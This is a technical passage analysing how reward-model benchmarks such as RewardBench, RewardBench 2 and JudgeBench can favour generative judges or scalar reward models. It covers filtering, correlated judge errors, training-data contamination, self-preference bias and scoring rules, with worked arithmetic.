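The Factuality domain of RewardBench 2 has the best-documented agreement filter of this kind. Malik and colleagues built it in four steps:

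1. They collected responses to users' questions from nine language models, ranging from Mistral 7B to GPT-4o. Some were ordinary answers. For others, they instructed the model to make subtle factual errors.
2. GPT-4o sorted the responses into accurate and inaccurate ones.
3. They combined one accurate response with three inaccurate ones to make an item, with the accurate response as the correct choice.
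4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the four responses and picked the most accurate. If its pick differed from GPT-4o's, they dropped the item.

The last step removed around 30% of the items and left 475. (The paper's main text describes the check slightly differently, as one where two models judge the accuracy of responses independently and a response gets a label only if they agree.) Malik and colleagues spot-checked the results but, unlike in Math, did not verify every item by hand.

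They did consider whether their way of assembling items might favour particular reward models. They compared versions with natural and planted errors, and with responses from one model or several. Scores on the versions correlated above 0.85, which they took as a sign that no version was unfair. But a high correlation doesn't rule out an advantage for one type of evaluator. If every judge gained 5 points on one version and every scalar model gained none, the correlation across a wide range of evaluators could still be that high. Malik and colleagues report no comparison of scores with and without the filter.

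### Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on the items it helped select

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 73.3% on the 475 items, even though each item was kept because its verdict had matched the label. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar reward model not used in the filtering, scored 84.6%. The difference of 11.3 points has a standard error of about 2.6, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Claude agreed with GPT-4o on about 70% of candidate items before the filter, and its score is also barely higher than that. Having picked the labelled response once seems to have made Claude only slightly more likely to pick it again.

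One possible explanation is that the filter was based on which response was most accurate, while the test had Claude either choose the best of the four responses or rate each one from 1 to 10. A thorough answer with one wrong date might be the best response overall without being the most accurate. This could explain why Claude scored below 100%, but not why it scored below the scalar model, which also wasn't told to judge only accuracy.

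Claude's verdicts may also vary between runs or with the order of the responses. Feng and colleagues gave three smaller judges 1,120 pairs in both orders. The two verdicts conflicted on 25% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for Qwen3-4B and 76% for Llama 3 8B. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, the most consistent judges in the study, did not keep the same preference in nearly a quarter of difficult cases.

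Variation matters here because a filter keeps lucky guesses, and luck doesn't repeat. Suppose Claude knows the answer to some items and picks one of the four responses at random on the rest. To agree with 70% of the labels, it would have to know 60% of the answers and guess a quarter of the remaining 40%. Of the items that stay in, six sevenths are ones it knows and one seventh are lucky guesses. When it judges them again, its expected accuracy is

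$$\frac{6}{7} + \frac{1}{7}\times\frac{1}{4} \approx 0.89.$$

That is well above 73%. Random variation alone would produce Claude's score only if Claude had around a 70% chance of picking the labelled response on almost every item. This seems unlikely for a mix of easy and hard questions, so random variation is probably not the whole explanation.

Ties may also have lowered Claude's published scores, if those scores come from ratings. Its 75.0% on the 183 Math prompts is some evidence that they do, because no whole number of correct answers gives that percentage, and Malik and colleagues describe partial credit only for ratings.

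The published scores can't show how much each of these contributed. One could find out by asking Claude the filter's original question again on the 475 items. If it picked the labelled response almost every time, the change of question or scoring would be the likely cause. If it picked that response only about 73% of the time, its verdicts would be too unstable to filter pairs using just one.

Claude's result shows that an agreement filter doesn't guarantee a high score even for the model that does the filtering. Not all judges did badly on Factuality. The Qwen version of LMUnit scored 87.2% and Claude Opus 4 scored 82.7%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 67.4%.

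Scalar reward models may also be connected to the labels through GPT-4o, which supplied the preferences in the 270,000-pair Tulu data set and sorted the Factuality responses. When Malik and colleagues compared the Tulu and Skywork data on five base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, the Tulu version scored 8.5 to 12.9 points higher on Factuality every time. One would expect this if the scalar models had learned GPT-4o's idea of accuracy, including its mistakes. Alternatively, the Tulu data may contain better examples of factual errors, or benefit from being more than three times as large. Size can't be a general advantage, though, because the Skywork versions did better on Focus and Safety with all five base models.

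### How a filter changes scores

Even with perfect labels, a filter can change the ranking of evaluators. Suppose a filter model and two evaluators are each right on 80% of pairs. One evaluator's errors are independent of the filter model's, and the other's have a correlation of 0.5 with them. The correlated evaluator and the filter model are then both right on 72% of pairs and both wrong on 12%. Only the evaluator is wrong on another 8%, and only the filter model is wrong on the remaining 8%.

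An agreement filter keeps the 80% of pairs that the filter model gets right. The correlated evaluator's accuracy on those is

$$P(\text{evaluator right} \mid \text{filter model right}) = \frac{0.72}{0.80} = 0.90.$$

A difficulty filter keeps the 20% of pairs that the filter model gets wrong, where the same evaluator's accuracy is

$$P(\text{evaluator right} \mid \text{filter model wrong}) = \frac{0.08}{0.20} = 0.40.$$

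The other evaluator scores 80% on both sets, because its errors have nothing to do with the filter model's.

| | All pairs | After the agreement filter | After the difficulty filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent errors | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 80% | 90% | 40% |

If generative judges share more errors with the filter model than scalar reward models do, an agreement filter favours the judges and a difficulty filter favours the scalar models.

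The difficulty filter also has a much larger effect than the agreement filter. If the filter model and the evaluator both have accuracy $a$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the agreement filter raises the evaluator's score by $\rho(1-a)$ and the difficulty filter lowers it by $\rho a$. At 80% accuracy, the loss is four times the gain, and this ratio grows as accuracy increases.

Real labels contain mistakes, which an agreement filter is meant to remove. Suppose 10% of the labels in the example are wrong at random. Before filtering, both evaluators score 74%. The filter keeps the 74% of pairs where the filter model agrees with the label, which reduces the share of wrong labels to 2.7%. But more than two thirds of the pairs it removes had correct labels and were misjudged by the filter model. After filtering, the evaluator with independent errors scores 78% and the correlated one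 scores 89%, even though they are equally accurate.

### How often strong judges make the same mistakes

A correlation of 0.5 between the errors of two strong generative judges is realistic. Kohli tested nine language models from seven families on natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The main test had 1,000 items, and the correct answer for each was the majority choice of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39 on this test and 0.44 on the pairs from the original RewardBench.

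Kohli converts these correlations into an effective number of independent votes. For $k$ judges with an average error correlation of $\bar\phi$, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. All nine agreed on 319 of the items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, unanimous verdicts would have been wrong only about 0.02% of the time.

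Judges from different companies were only slightly less correlated than judges from the same company, averaging 0.39 compared with 0.44. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 0.59. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) does find substantially higher correlations between models from the same developer, but also between more accurate models. Asking Kohli's judges to reason before answering raised their average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

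On the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine judges still supplied only 2.7 effective votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.30 between their errors. Ambiguous items may explain some of the correlation across the full set, because when annotators split almost evenly and most judges take the minority view, all of those judges count as wrong.

Kohli avoided RewardBench 2 because GPT-4o and Claude had helped make its Factuality labels, so testing judges from the same families on it would be circular. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) did use it in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, testing newer judges on 400 pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and two of them were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be.

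Judges don't fail on the same pairs just because they are all generative. The average correlation between their failures was 0.20 among five small open-weight judges and only 0.07 between the small judges and the frontier ones. A filter that uses a frontier model would therefore mostly affect the scores of other frontier models. With these figures, an agreement filter would raise a frontier judge's score from 92% to about 96% and an open-weight judge's from 66% to about 67%. A difficulty filter would lower the frontier judge's score to about 40% and the open-weight judge's to about 55%, reversing their order.

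But the correlation of 0.56 may itself result from wrong labels. When a label is wrong, every judge that gets the pair right is marked wrong, so accurate judges appear to share an error. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong and each judge makes real mistakes on about 3% of pairs, independently of the others. Each judge would then appear to be wrong on about 8% of pairs, and the correlation between their apparent errors would be 0.56, the same as Hossain and colleagues found. When they reversed up to 10% of the labels at random to test the effect of wrong labels, the correlation barely moved. However, they report this test for open-weight judges with an average accuracy of about 63%, whose real mistakes far outnumber the errors that wrong labels would add. To find out whether wrong labels explain the correlation, someone would have to check by hand the pairs that all three frontier judges got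 wrong.

### Whether scalar reward models share these mistakes

Which kind of evaluator the filtering favours, if either, depends on whether scalar reward models share fewer errors with the filter model than generative judges do. Neither Kohli nor Hossain and colleagues tested scalar models. A model that writes nothing seems likely to make different mistakes from one that reasons in words, but Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found evidence against a similar assumption.

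Rao and Callison-Burch studied two models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, that assign probabilities to a fixed list of answers and write no text. Both models and three generative judges assessed the same essays, dialogues and chatbot replies against written criteria, and human ratings served as the labels. The researchers took each model's most confident errors and counted how often the judges gave the same wrong answer. The judges repeated 96.0% of Jev's errors, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

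These percentages exaggerate how similar the models are in general, because they cover only 84 confident errors per model. Many of the errors are also debatable. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items rated by several people, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. Across all of Jev's errors, the judges still repeated its answer more often than expected on each of the seven sets of graded criteria, by 9 to 34 points.

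Jev and the Decider are not scalar reward models trained on preference pairs, so these results can't give a value of $\rho$ for one. The results do show that a model that writes no text doesn't necessarily make independent errors. A scalar model trained on GPT-4o's preferences could share more errors with GPT-4o than a small judge from another company does. If so, an agreement filter that used GPT-4o would favour the scalar model.

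### Requiring two judges to agree

The Factuality procedure relies on Claude to catch GPT-4o's mistakes, which works only if Claude doesn't make the same ones. Suppose each is right on 80% of pairs. If their errors are independent, the filter cuts the share of wrong labels from 20% to 6%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.59, as Kohli measured for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both are wrong on 13% of pairs and both right on 73%, so 15% of the labels that pass the filter are wrong.

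The true figure for Factuality could be higher or lower, because Malik and colleagues used an earlier Claude model on a different task. Each item has four responses, so two judges can also pick different wrong ones, and the filter then removes the item.

Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem if they share a weakness. Hossain and colleagues showed this with five open-weight models, each with two prompts, judging 2,000 pairs. They kept the 969 pairs on which at least 75% of the judges agreed and reversed 20% of the labels in two ways. When the reversed labels favoured features such as length, the judges' majority matched the label on 90% of the pairs they kept. When the reversals targeted pairs that judges prone to order bias had already misjudged, the figure fell to 79%. Hossain and colleagues designed the second case to make the panel fail, so the result shows that such failures are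 possible but doesn't measure how common they are.

Builders can choose a second model that makes different errors from the first, as long as it is accurate enough to be useful. On RewardBench 2, adding five small judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But three frontier judges from different companies reached 93.3% with only 1.4 effective votes. Independence is a poor target by itself, since even a judge that guesses at random is independent.

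### Difficulty filters and the model that sets the difficulty

A difficulty filter should, by this arithmetic, hurt models similar to the one that sets the difficulty. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports this effect for an earlier generation of language models. The study kept only the test examples that were hard for one model, then ranked other models on them. The filtering changed the ranking, and models that shared a pretrained base with the filter model never rose in rank.

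JudgeBench's penalty of about 8 points for models that judge their own pairs fits the same pattern. A builder who kept only the pairs that one scalar reward model got wrong would likewise put similar scalar models at a disadvantage.

Difficulty filters also concentrate wrong labels, because a good model tends to disagree with a wrong label, which makes the pair look difficult. In the example with 5% wrong labels and judges with a measured accuracy of 92%, about 60% of the pairs that a judge appears to get wrong are mislabelled. A difficulty filter would remove most of the correctly labelled pairs and keep nearly all of the mislabelled ones. This is less of a problem for JudgeBench, where a program checks the answers, than it would be for a benchmark labelled by a language model.

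### What the discarded items could reveal

The direct way to measure how much a filter favours generative judges or scalar reward models is to score both on the items it removed. Malik and colleagues don't give scores for the discarded Factuality items, and neither Kohli nor Hossain and colleagues ran such a test. It is therefore unknown which kind of evaluator the filtering favours in Factuality, or by how much.

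The share of items removed does limit how large it can be. If the filter removed 30%, the gap on the full set is

$$\text{gap}_{\text{all}} = 0.7 \times \text{gap}_{\text{kept}} + 0.3 \times \text{gap}_{\text{discarded}}.$$

Claude 3.7 Sonnet trails the Skywork model by 11.3 points on the retained items, so it would need to lead by 26 points on the discarded ones to match it overall. Claude Opus 4 trails by only 1.9 points and would need a lead of less than 5. The filter could plausibly have put the Skywork model ahead of Claude Opus 4, but it is unlikely to have put it ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

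This calculation needs correct labels for the discarded items, but those labels are in dispute. Scoring evaluators against GPT-4o's original choices would reward agreement with GPT-4o. The filter removed only about 200 items, so people could check them all by hand, correct wrong labels and drop items with no clear answer. The rest could then go back into the benchmark, which would no longer exclude questions just because Claude had misjudged them.

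## Overlap between the benchmark and an evaluator's training

An evaluator can also score well on a benchmark because its training resembled the test. Its training data may include the benchmark's prompts, text from a model that generated the benchmark's responses, or preferences from the model that labelled them. The evaluator may also be built on one of the models that generated the responses. A search for shared text can detect copied prompts, but it will miss these links through a shared model.

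### A benchmark made of public data sets

Copied prompts are a particular risk for the original RewardBench, because most of it came from data that was already public. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, assembled it from five groups of preference pairs:

| Section | Pairs | Main sources |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 358 | AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, two chatbot tests |
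| Chat Hard | 456 | MT-Bench and LLMBar |
| Safety | 740 | XSTest, Do-Not-Answer and a refusals data set |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | PRM800K (mathematics) and HumanEvalPack (code) |
| Prior Sets | about 17,200 | Test sets of four older preference collections |

Prior Sets overlaps with training by design, because it draws on collections whose training portions many developers use to train reward models. Those models have therefore already learned the annotators' preferences. Eight dedicated reward models in the 2024 top 20 scored between 71% and 75% on this section, while most of the chat models scored between 48% and 56%. Llama 3 70B Instruct, a general chat model, reached 70.4%, so a model can do well without that familiarity. Lambert and colleagues gave Prior Sets half the weight of the other sections, partly because its labels are noisy. Later comparisons often leave it out, including the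 one in the Skywork paper discussed next.

### The Skywork case

The best-documented case of copied prompts involves the Skywork preference data, on which many scalar reward models have been trained. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) selected about 82,000 pairs from seven public data sets and trained two scalar models on them. The larger one, built on Gemma 2 27B, reached the top of the RewardBench leaderboard.

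The RewardBench team then told them that about 5,000 of their prompts might overlap with the benchmark. These prompts were in Magpie Ultra, a data set written by Llama 3.1 405B. In the Magpie method, a chat model receives only the text that normally comes before a user's message, then writes the message itself and answers it. The team suspected that Llama had been trained on the benchmark's prompts and was reproducing them. Some of those prompts come from Alpaca, a widely used training set, so Llama could have learned them without anyone training it on RewardBench.

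Liu and colleagues used a script from the RewardBench team to search for shared runs of seven to thirteen words. They removed the matching Magpie Ultra pairs and released the remaining 77,000 or so pairs as version 0.2. They also searched two other popular preference datasets.

| Preference data | Training prompts that match RewardBench | RewardBench prompts with a match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork, version 0.1 | 5,402 | 673 |
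| Skywork, version 0.2 | 445 | 460 |
| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |

The cleaning removed 92% of the matching training prompts, but two thirds of the affected benchmark prompts still had a match in the data. Some of the remaining matches may be coincidences, because two unrelated requests can share seven words.

If the copied prompts had inflated the scores, retraining on the cleaned data should have lowered them. Instead, both models improved slightly:

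| | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, version 0.1 | 92.5 | 95.8 | 87.3 | 90.6 | 96.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, version 0.2 | 93.1 | 94.7 | 88.4 | 92.7 | 96.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B, version 0.1 | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B, version 0.2 | 94.3 | 96.1 | 89.9 | 93.0 | 98.1 |

Removing every pair with a matching prompt, from all seven sources, gave almost the same results. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs expressed preferences that conflicted with RewardBench's. That is possible because the pairs shared only prompts with the benchmark, not responses or labels. Llama had written new responses to those prompts, and ArmoRM, another scalar reward model, had picked the best and worst of five.

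The improvements of 0.5 and 0.6 points are too small to prove that the copied prompts lowered the scores, particularly with one training run per version, but they make it unlikely that the prompts raised the scores much. GPT-4o scored 86.7 on the same benchmark, so the Gemma model led this generative judge by 7.1 points before the cleaning and 7.6 after it.

Preference 700K had the most matches with RewardBench prompts of any data set searched, but models trained on it scored only 86.9 (Llama) and 88.1 (Gemma). The number of copied prompts is therefore a poor predictor of how much a data set raises RewardBench scores.

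### Data that suits a benchmark without copying it

The difference in scores between models trained on Preference 700K and those trained on the Skywork data is largest on Chat Hard, at about 20 points for both base models. About half of that section consists of LLMBar pairs in which the rejected response answers a similar but different prompt. The Skywork data include the 8,504 OffsetBias pairs, more than a third of which were constructed the same way. A search for shared words would not detect this similarity. The similarity probably explains part of the 20 points, although Nemotron-4-340B, which was trained on a different data set, also did well on Chat Hard, with 87.1.

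Malik and colleagues trained scalar models that allow a cleaner comparison of preference data. The models in the next table were all trained from Tulu 3 8B SFT with the same learning rate, for a single pass through the data. The Tulu row averages two runs.

| Preference data | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | PPE, human votes | PPE, program-checked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tulu | 78.8 | 59.5 | 67.1 | 63.5 | 59.8 |
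| Skywork | 87.1 | 65.8 | 66.1 | 61.0 | 59.5 |
| Both | 85.9 | 68.0 | 68.4 | 62.9 | 60.8 |

Training the scalar model on the Skywork data instead of the Tulu data raises its score by 8 points on RewardBench and 6 on RewardBench 2, but does not raise it on the other three benchmarks. The gap between the scalar model and a judge with fixed scores would therefore change by 8 points on RewardBench and 1 point on RM-Bench, depending on which of these public data sets the scalar model was trained on. Adding the Tulu data to the Skywork data raises the score on every benchmark in the table except the original RewardBench, where it falls by 1.2 points. The two Tulu runs differed by up to 2 points on a single benchmark, so only the larger differences are reliable.

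Most of RewardBench 2's prompts were unpublished, so copied prompts can't explain the gain on it. Models trained on the Skywork data seem to learn skills that both versions of RewardBench test, such as refusing dangerous requests and noticing off-topic answers. These skills are a fair advantage for a team that needs them, but they aren't evidence that scalar models judge better in general.

Developers also fit their models to a benchmark by using its scores to make design choices. Liu and colleagues compared eight loss functions by their RewardBench scores. They later used several language models to filter their data further and reached 96.8 with the Gemma model. They did not release that version, partly because they couldn't tell whether the score reflected overfitting or a better reward signal.

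Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 were less closely correlated for other developers' models on the leaderboard than for their own, which they had not tuned to either benchmark. They suggest that some of the other developers' models had been fitted to the first version. However, the difference may also arise because their own models had more in common and included a few deliberately bad ones, which widens the range of scores and so raises the correlation. The correlation is 0.97 for the 17 models they list with both scores, and about 0.90 without the three worst.

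Tan and colleagues suspected contamination in RewardBench's Reasoning section, where the best models reached 97%, because developers often train reward models on PRM800K, the source of the section's mathematics pairs. They didn't test for contamination, and the Skywork results suggest that a model can score highly without training on PRM800K. Skywork's seven data sources don't include it, yet the Gemma model trained on the cleaned data scored 98.1 on Reasoning. Gemma or Llama could still have been trained on PRM800K earlier. The pairs may also just be easy for current models.

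### Responses from a familiar model

Researchers already knew that generative judges tend to prefer their own text. Malik and colleagues tested whether scalar reward models also prefer text from the language models they are built on. They had eight language models each respond to 977 prompts, then scored every response with reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen. To compare reward models with different scales, they converted each one's scores for a prompt into ranks and averaged the ranks over the prompts.

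The test for bias compared how Llama-based, Tulu-based and Qwen-based reward models ranked the same responses. If the Llama-based models rank Llama's responses higher than the others do, response quality can't be the reason, because all the models scored the same text. A high average rank for Llama's responses would not by itself indicate bias, since the responses differed in quality.

Each group of reward models ranked its own base model's text higher than the other groups did. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it remained after the models were separated by training data. Training data also had an effect, with models trained on the Tulu preferences ranking Tulu's responses higher than models trained on the Skywork data did. The Tulu preference data include responses written by a Tulu model, so these reward models had been trained on text similar to what they were ranking.

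This bias raises an evaluator's benchmark score if the familiar model wrote mostly chosen responses, and lowers it if that model wrote mostly rejected ones. In RewardBench's Chat section, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen response in 100 pairs and a Tulu model wrote it in another 95. An evaluator that favours either model's style gains only a little there, because most leading evaluators already score above 94% on Chat.

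RewardBench 2 limits the effect by drawing responses from 20 models. For precise instruction following, all four responses to a prompt come from the same model, so a preference for that model can't affect the choice. None of the responses in the five domains with published source models came from Google's Gemini models, so Gemini 2.5 Pro did not gain its 12-point lead over the Skywork scalar model on Math by recognising its own text.

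### Preferences passed on through training data

A judge may also favour text from a model that learned from it. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes three relationships between the judge and the model that generated the training data. The two can be the same model, one can be derived from the other (through further training or training on its outputs), or both can belong to the same family.

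In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues trained separate copies of a small "student" model on each set of answers. They used base models without earlier chat training to reduce the influence of other models. The students then answered the questions in Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, and the three large models judged the students' answers in pairs.

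Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$, when that student competes with the student of model $j$. The leakage score for a pair of judges is

$$L = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii} - A_{ij}}{A_{ij}} + \frac{W_{jj} - A_{ji}}{A_{ji}}\right), \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{W_{ii} + W_{ij}}{2}.$$

Suppose each judge gives its own student a 60% win rate, while the other judge gives that student 40%. The average for each student is 50%. Each judge's win rate for its own student is 20% above that average in relative terms, so the leakage score is 20%. If both judges agree on the win rates, the score is 0.

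| The two judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the bias affects most pairs of judges, but every large score involves Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama show almost no bias towards their own students when compared with each other, perhaps because their preferences are similar. The score compares two judges, so it can't show which of them is biased.

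They used the GPT-4o and Gemini pair with Mistral students to test other relationships and training methods.

| How the student is related to the judge | Leakage score |
| --- | --- |
| Trained on the judge's own responses | 23.6% |
| Trained on responses from another student of the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Trained on responses from a closely related version of the judge | 8.9% |
| Trained on responses from a more distant version | 2.8% |
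| Trained on the judge's choices between pairs of responses | 5.2% |
| Given four of the judge's responses as examples, without training | −2.7% |

The judge's taste is almost as strong in a second generation of students. It is much weaker in students that learned only from the judge's choices, which resemble the labels used to train a scalar reward model. The experiment doesn't show how much of a judge's taste a reward model would pick up, because these students write responses, whereas a scalar reward model learns to predict the choices themselves.

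Style accounts for part of the bias. In a repeat with a newer Gemini judge, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the responses to neutralise their style. This cut the score from 17.5% to 9.0% for GPT-4o and Gemini, and from 18.8% to 14.6% for Llama and Gemini. The judges identified their own students' text with accuracy close to or below chance, but a small classifier trained for the purpose could tell which of the three students had written a response 82.4% of the time. Asking a judge whether it recognises a response is therefore not a reliable check.

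Most of these experiments measure how judges rank chatbots, not how accurately they match a benchmark's labels. Li and colleagues came closer to measuring accuracy in a smaller test, using human-labelled pairs in which one response came from a model related to GPT-4, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. GPT-4's error rate was 17.8 points higher when people preferred the unrelated response than when they preferred the related one. Having GPT-4 reason before its verdict reduced the difference only to 15.6 points, while correcting its scores with a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3.

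An error difference of that size can change a benchmark score considerably. Suppose a judge is wrong on 21.1% of pairs whose chosen response comes from its relative, and on 38.9% of pairs whose rejected response does. Its accuracy depends on how often the relative wrote the chosen response:

| Share of chosen responses written by the relative | Judge's accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | 64.7% |
| 50% | 70.0% |
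| 80% | 75.3% |

The 30% average error rate is invented, but the 17.8-point difference was measured. Benchmark builders can keep the bias from changing a judge's overall score by having each model write chosen and rejected responses equally often. The relationship may not explain the whole difference. Vicuna's responses might have features that mislead most judges, and Li and colleagues don't report how an unrelated judge did on the same pairs.

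### Does RewardBench favour models trained on GPT-4's preferences?

Wu and colleagues claim that the benchmark favours models trained on GPT-4's preferences. They base this on a formatting clue in its mathematics pairs, where many chosen responses put the final answer in a box. They cite an earlier study for this pattern, but report no test of whether it benefits those models.

The clue is a real concern, but its connection to GPT-4 is doubtful. Lambert and colleagues explain that the chosen responses in these pairs are human-written reference solutions, and the rejected ones are incorrect solutions from a language model. An evaluator could learn to prefer boxed answers from GPT-4's preferences, but also from any other training data in which boxed answers are usually correct.

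The clue also affects only an eighth of the overall score, because the 447 mathematics pairs count for half of the Reasoning section, which is one of four sections in the average. If the clue raised an evaluator's accuracy on these pairs from 80% to 100%, the evaluator's overall score would rise by only 2.5 points, though that could still reverse a close comparison. For example, the 8-billion-parameter fast-slow judge trails Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B by 1.8 points when it always reasons and by 1.7 in its hybrid mode.

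Elsewhere in RewardBench, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 100 of the chosen responses in Chat, while GPT-4 wrote the unhelpful, rejected responses for 47 pairs in Chat Hard. A preference for GPT-4's style would lower an evaluator's score on those 47 pairs.

If the claim were true in general, models trained on GPT-4's preferences should do especially well on RewardBench. In the available comparisons, they did worse than models trained on the Skywork data, where GPT-4 labelled only about 10% of the pairs. Models trained on Preference 700K, which has more than half of its labels from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, scored about 6 points below the Skywork models. The Tulu data, labelled entirely by GPT-4o, did 8 points worse than the Skywork data in the comparison by Malik and colleagues. These data sets differ in many other ways, which could hide a small advantage from GPT-4's labels. To test the claim about mathematics,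 someone could give both responses in each pair the same final format and see which evaluators' scores fall.

### Labels that pass on a judge's taste

A scalar reward model trained on GPT-4o's 270,000 choices in the Tulu data learns to reproduce a generative judge's preferences. On a benchmark that GPT-4o labelled, it could score higher by making the same mistakes as GPT-4o, just as another generative judge could.

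RewardBench 2 offers mixed evidence that this happens. Models trained on the Tulu data beat those trained on the Skywork data on Factuality, which GPT-4o helped to label. But they scored 5 to 9 points lower on Safety, with all five base models, even though GPT-4o also helped to decide which responses in that domain complied with a request. If learning GPT-4o's preferences helped wherever GPT-4o had supplied labels, the Tulu-trained models should have done better in both domains.

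Safety is an imperfect counterexample. Malik and colleagues gave GPT-4o detailed criteria and checked every Safety item by hand, which reduced the influence of GPT-4o's own preferences. The Skywork data also include 6,709 pairs about harmful requests. In a controlled test, GPT-4o, another judge and a group of people would label the same training pairs. One could then train a scalar model on each set of labels and score all three models against benchmark labels from each source. If a labeller's preferences carry over to the model trained on its labels, each model should do best on labels from its own source, after allowing for differences in label accuracy.

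A scalar model can also learn its preferences from another scalar model. ArmoRM determined which response was labelled better in 73% of the original Skywork training pairs, people or human-made labels in 17%, and GPT-4 in the remaining 10%. Both Skywork models still scored higher than ArmoRM on RewardBench (92.5 and 93.8 against 90.8), so a model can outscore the one that labelled most of its training data. ArmoRM may itself have learned from other models' labels, which would make the origin of a preference difficult to trace.

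### Which kind gains more

Researchers can find far more overlap in scalar reward models than in closed judges such as GPT-4o, whose training data are private. The Skywork developers published their data, which let the RewardBench team notice the copied prompts and let others measure their effect. A table that reports contamination for scalar models but leaves the column blank for closed judges may make the judges look less contaminated than they are.

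The Skywork case is a reason to suspect that general-purpose language models have also been trained on benchmark prompts. If the RewardBench team is right about Llama 3.1 405B, that chat model's training data contained the benchmark's prompts before the scalar models' data did. Developers use such chat models as judges, and other companies may have trained theirs on the same public data.

Memorised answers could help a judge more than memorised prompts helped the Skywork models. On JudgeBench, judges do well by solving the question themselves, and a judge that has memorised the answer can skip much of that work. Tan and colleagues reduced this risk by taking their reasoning, mathematics and coding questions from LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, which collect new problems so that models are less likely to have trained on them. But those questions have been public since 2024, so a judge released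 in 2026 could have trained on them. A scalar model could also benefit if its base model had memorised the answers, but it would have to use them without writing out a solution.

Wu and colleagues took 14,621 of their generative judge's 20,000 training examples from a collection of Skywork pairs, so the judge may share some of the advantage that scalar models get from Skywork data on RewardBench. Comparing this judge with a Skywork scalar model controls for training data better than comparing GPT-4o with one, though the scalar model still learned from far more examples.

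Shared training data also makes the scalar models less independent of each other. Tan and colleagues found that the five scalar models they tested on JudgeBench scored between 59% and 64%, and they attribute this narrow range to training on similar public preference sets. The similar scores are therefore weaker evidence about the scalar design than they would be if the models were unrelated.

On present evidence, some scalar models have a clear advantage on RewardBench because their preference data fits the benchmark. The advantage was around 8 points in the one controlled comparison. Copied prompts gave the Skywork models no measurable benefit. The size of either effect is unknown for closed judges, so it is unclear whether generative judges or scalar models gain more overall. Benchmark builders can learn something about closed judges by writing new items to the same specification, keeping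 them private, and comparing each evaluator's scores on the old and new sets. If judges' scores drop more than scalar models' scores on new items of equal difficulty, memorised content was probably helping the judges on the old ones.

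## Scoring rules for verdicts, ratings and ties

Once the pairs and labels are final, benchmark builders must turn each evaluator's output into a score. This is simple for a scalar reward model, because the response with the higher number wins. A generative judge can change its verdict when the responses swap places, call a pair a tie, give both responses the same rating, or produce no verdict. The builders decide how to score each of these outcomes, and their choice can change the gap between two evaluators by more than 9 points on the same pairs.

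### The order-swap rule

Many judges favour the response in a particular position. Tan and colleagues therefore had each judge on JudgeBench assess every pair twice, with the responses in opposite orders. An alternative to their way of combining the two verdicts is to score each separately and average the scores, with half credit for a tie.

| The two verdicts | Points under the order-swap rule | Points under averaging |
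| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, correct | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, tie | 1 | 0.75 |
| Correct, wrong | 0 | 0.5 |
| Tie, tie | 0 | 0.5 |
| Tie, wrong | 0 | 0.25 |
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 |

A scalar model that scores responses one at a time gives the same verdict in both orders, so it scores 50% by guessing under either rule. Under the order-swap rule, a judge that guesses afresh in each order must be right twice, so its expected score is 25%. This rises to 33% if the judge can also declare a tie and picks the three options equally often. A judge that always picks the first response scores 0. Mistral 7B, a small chat model, scored 7.4% when Tan and colleagues gave it their simplest prompt, because it chose the first response in 624 of 700 trials. Averaging would have given it about 50%.

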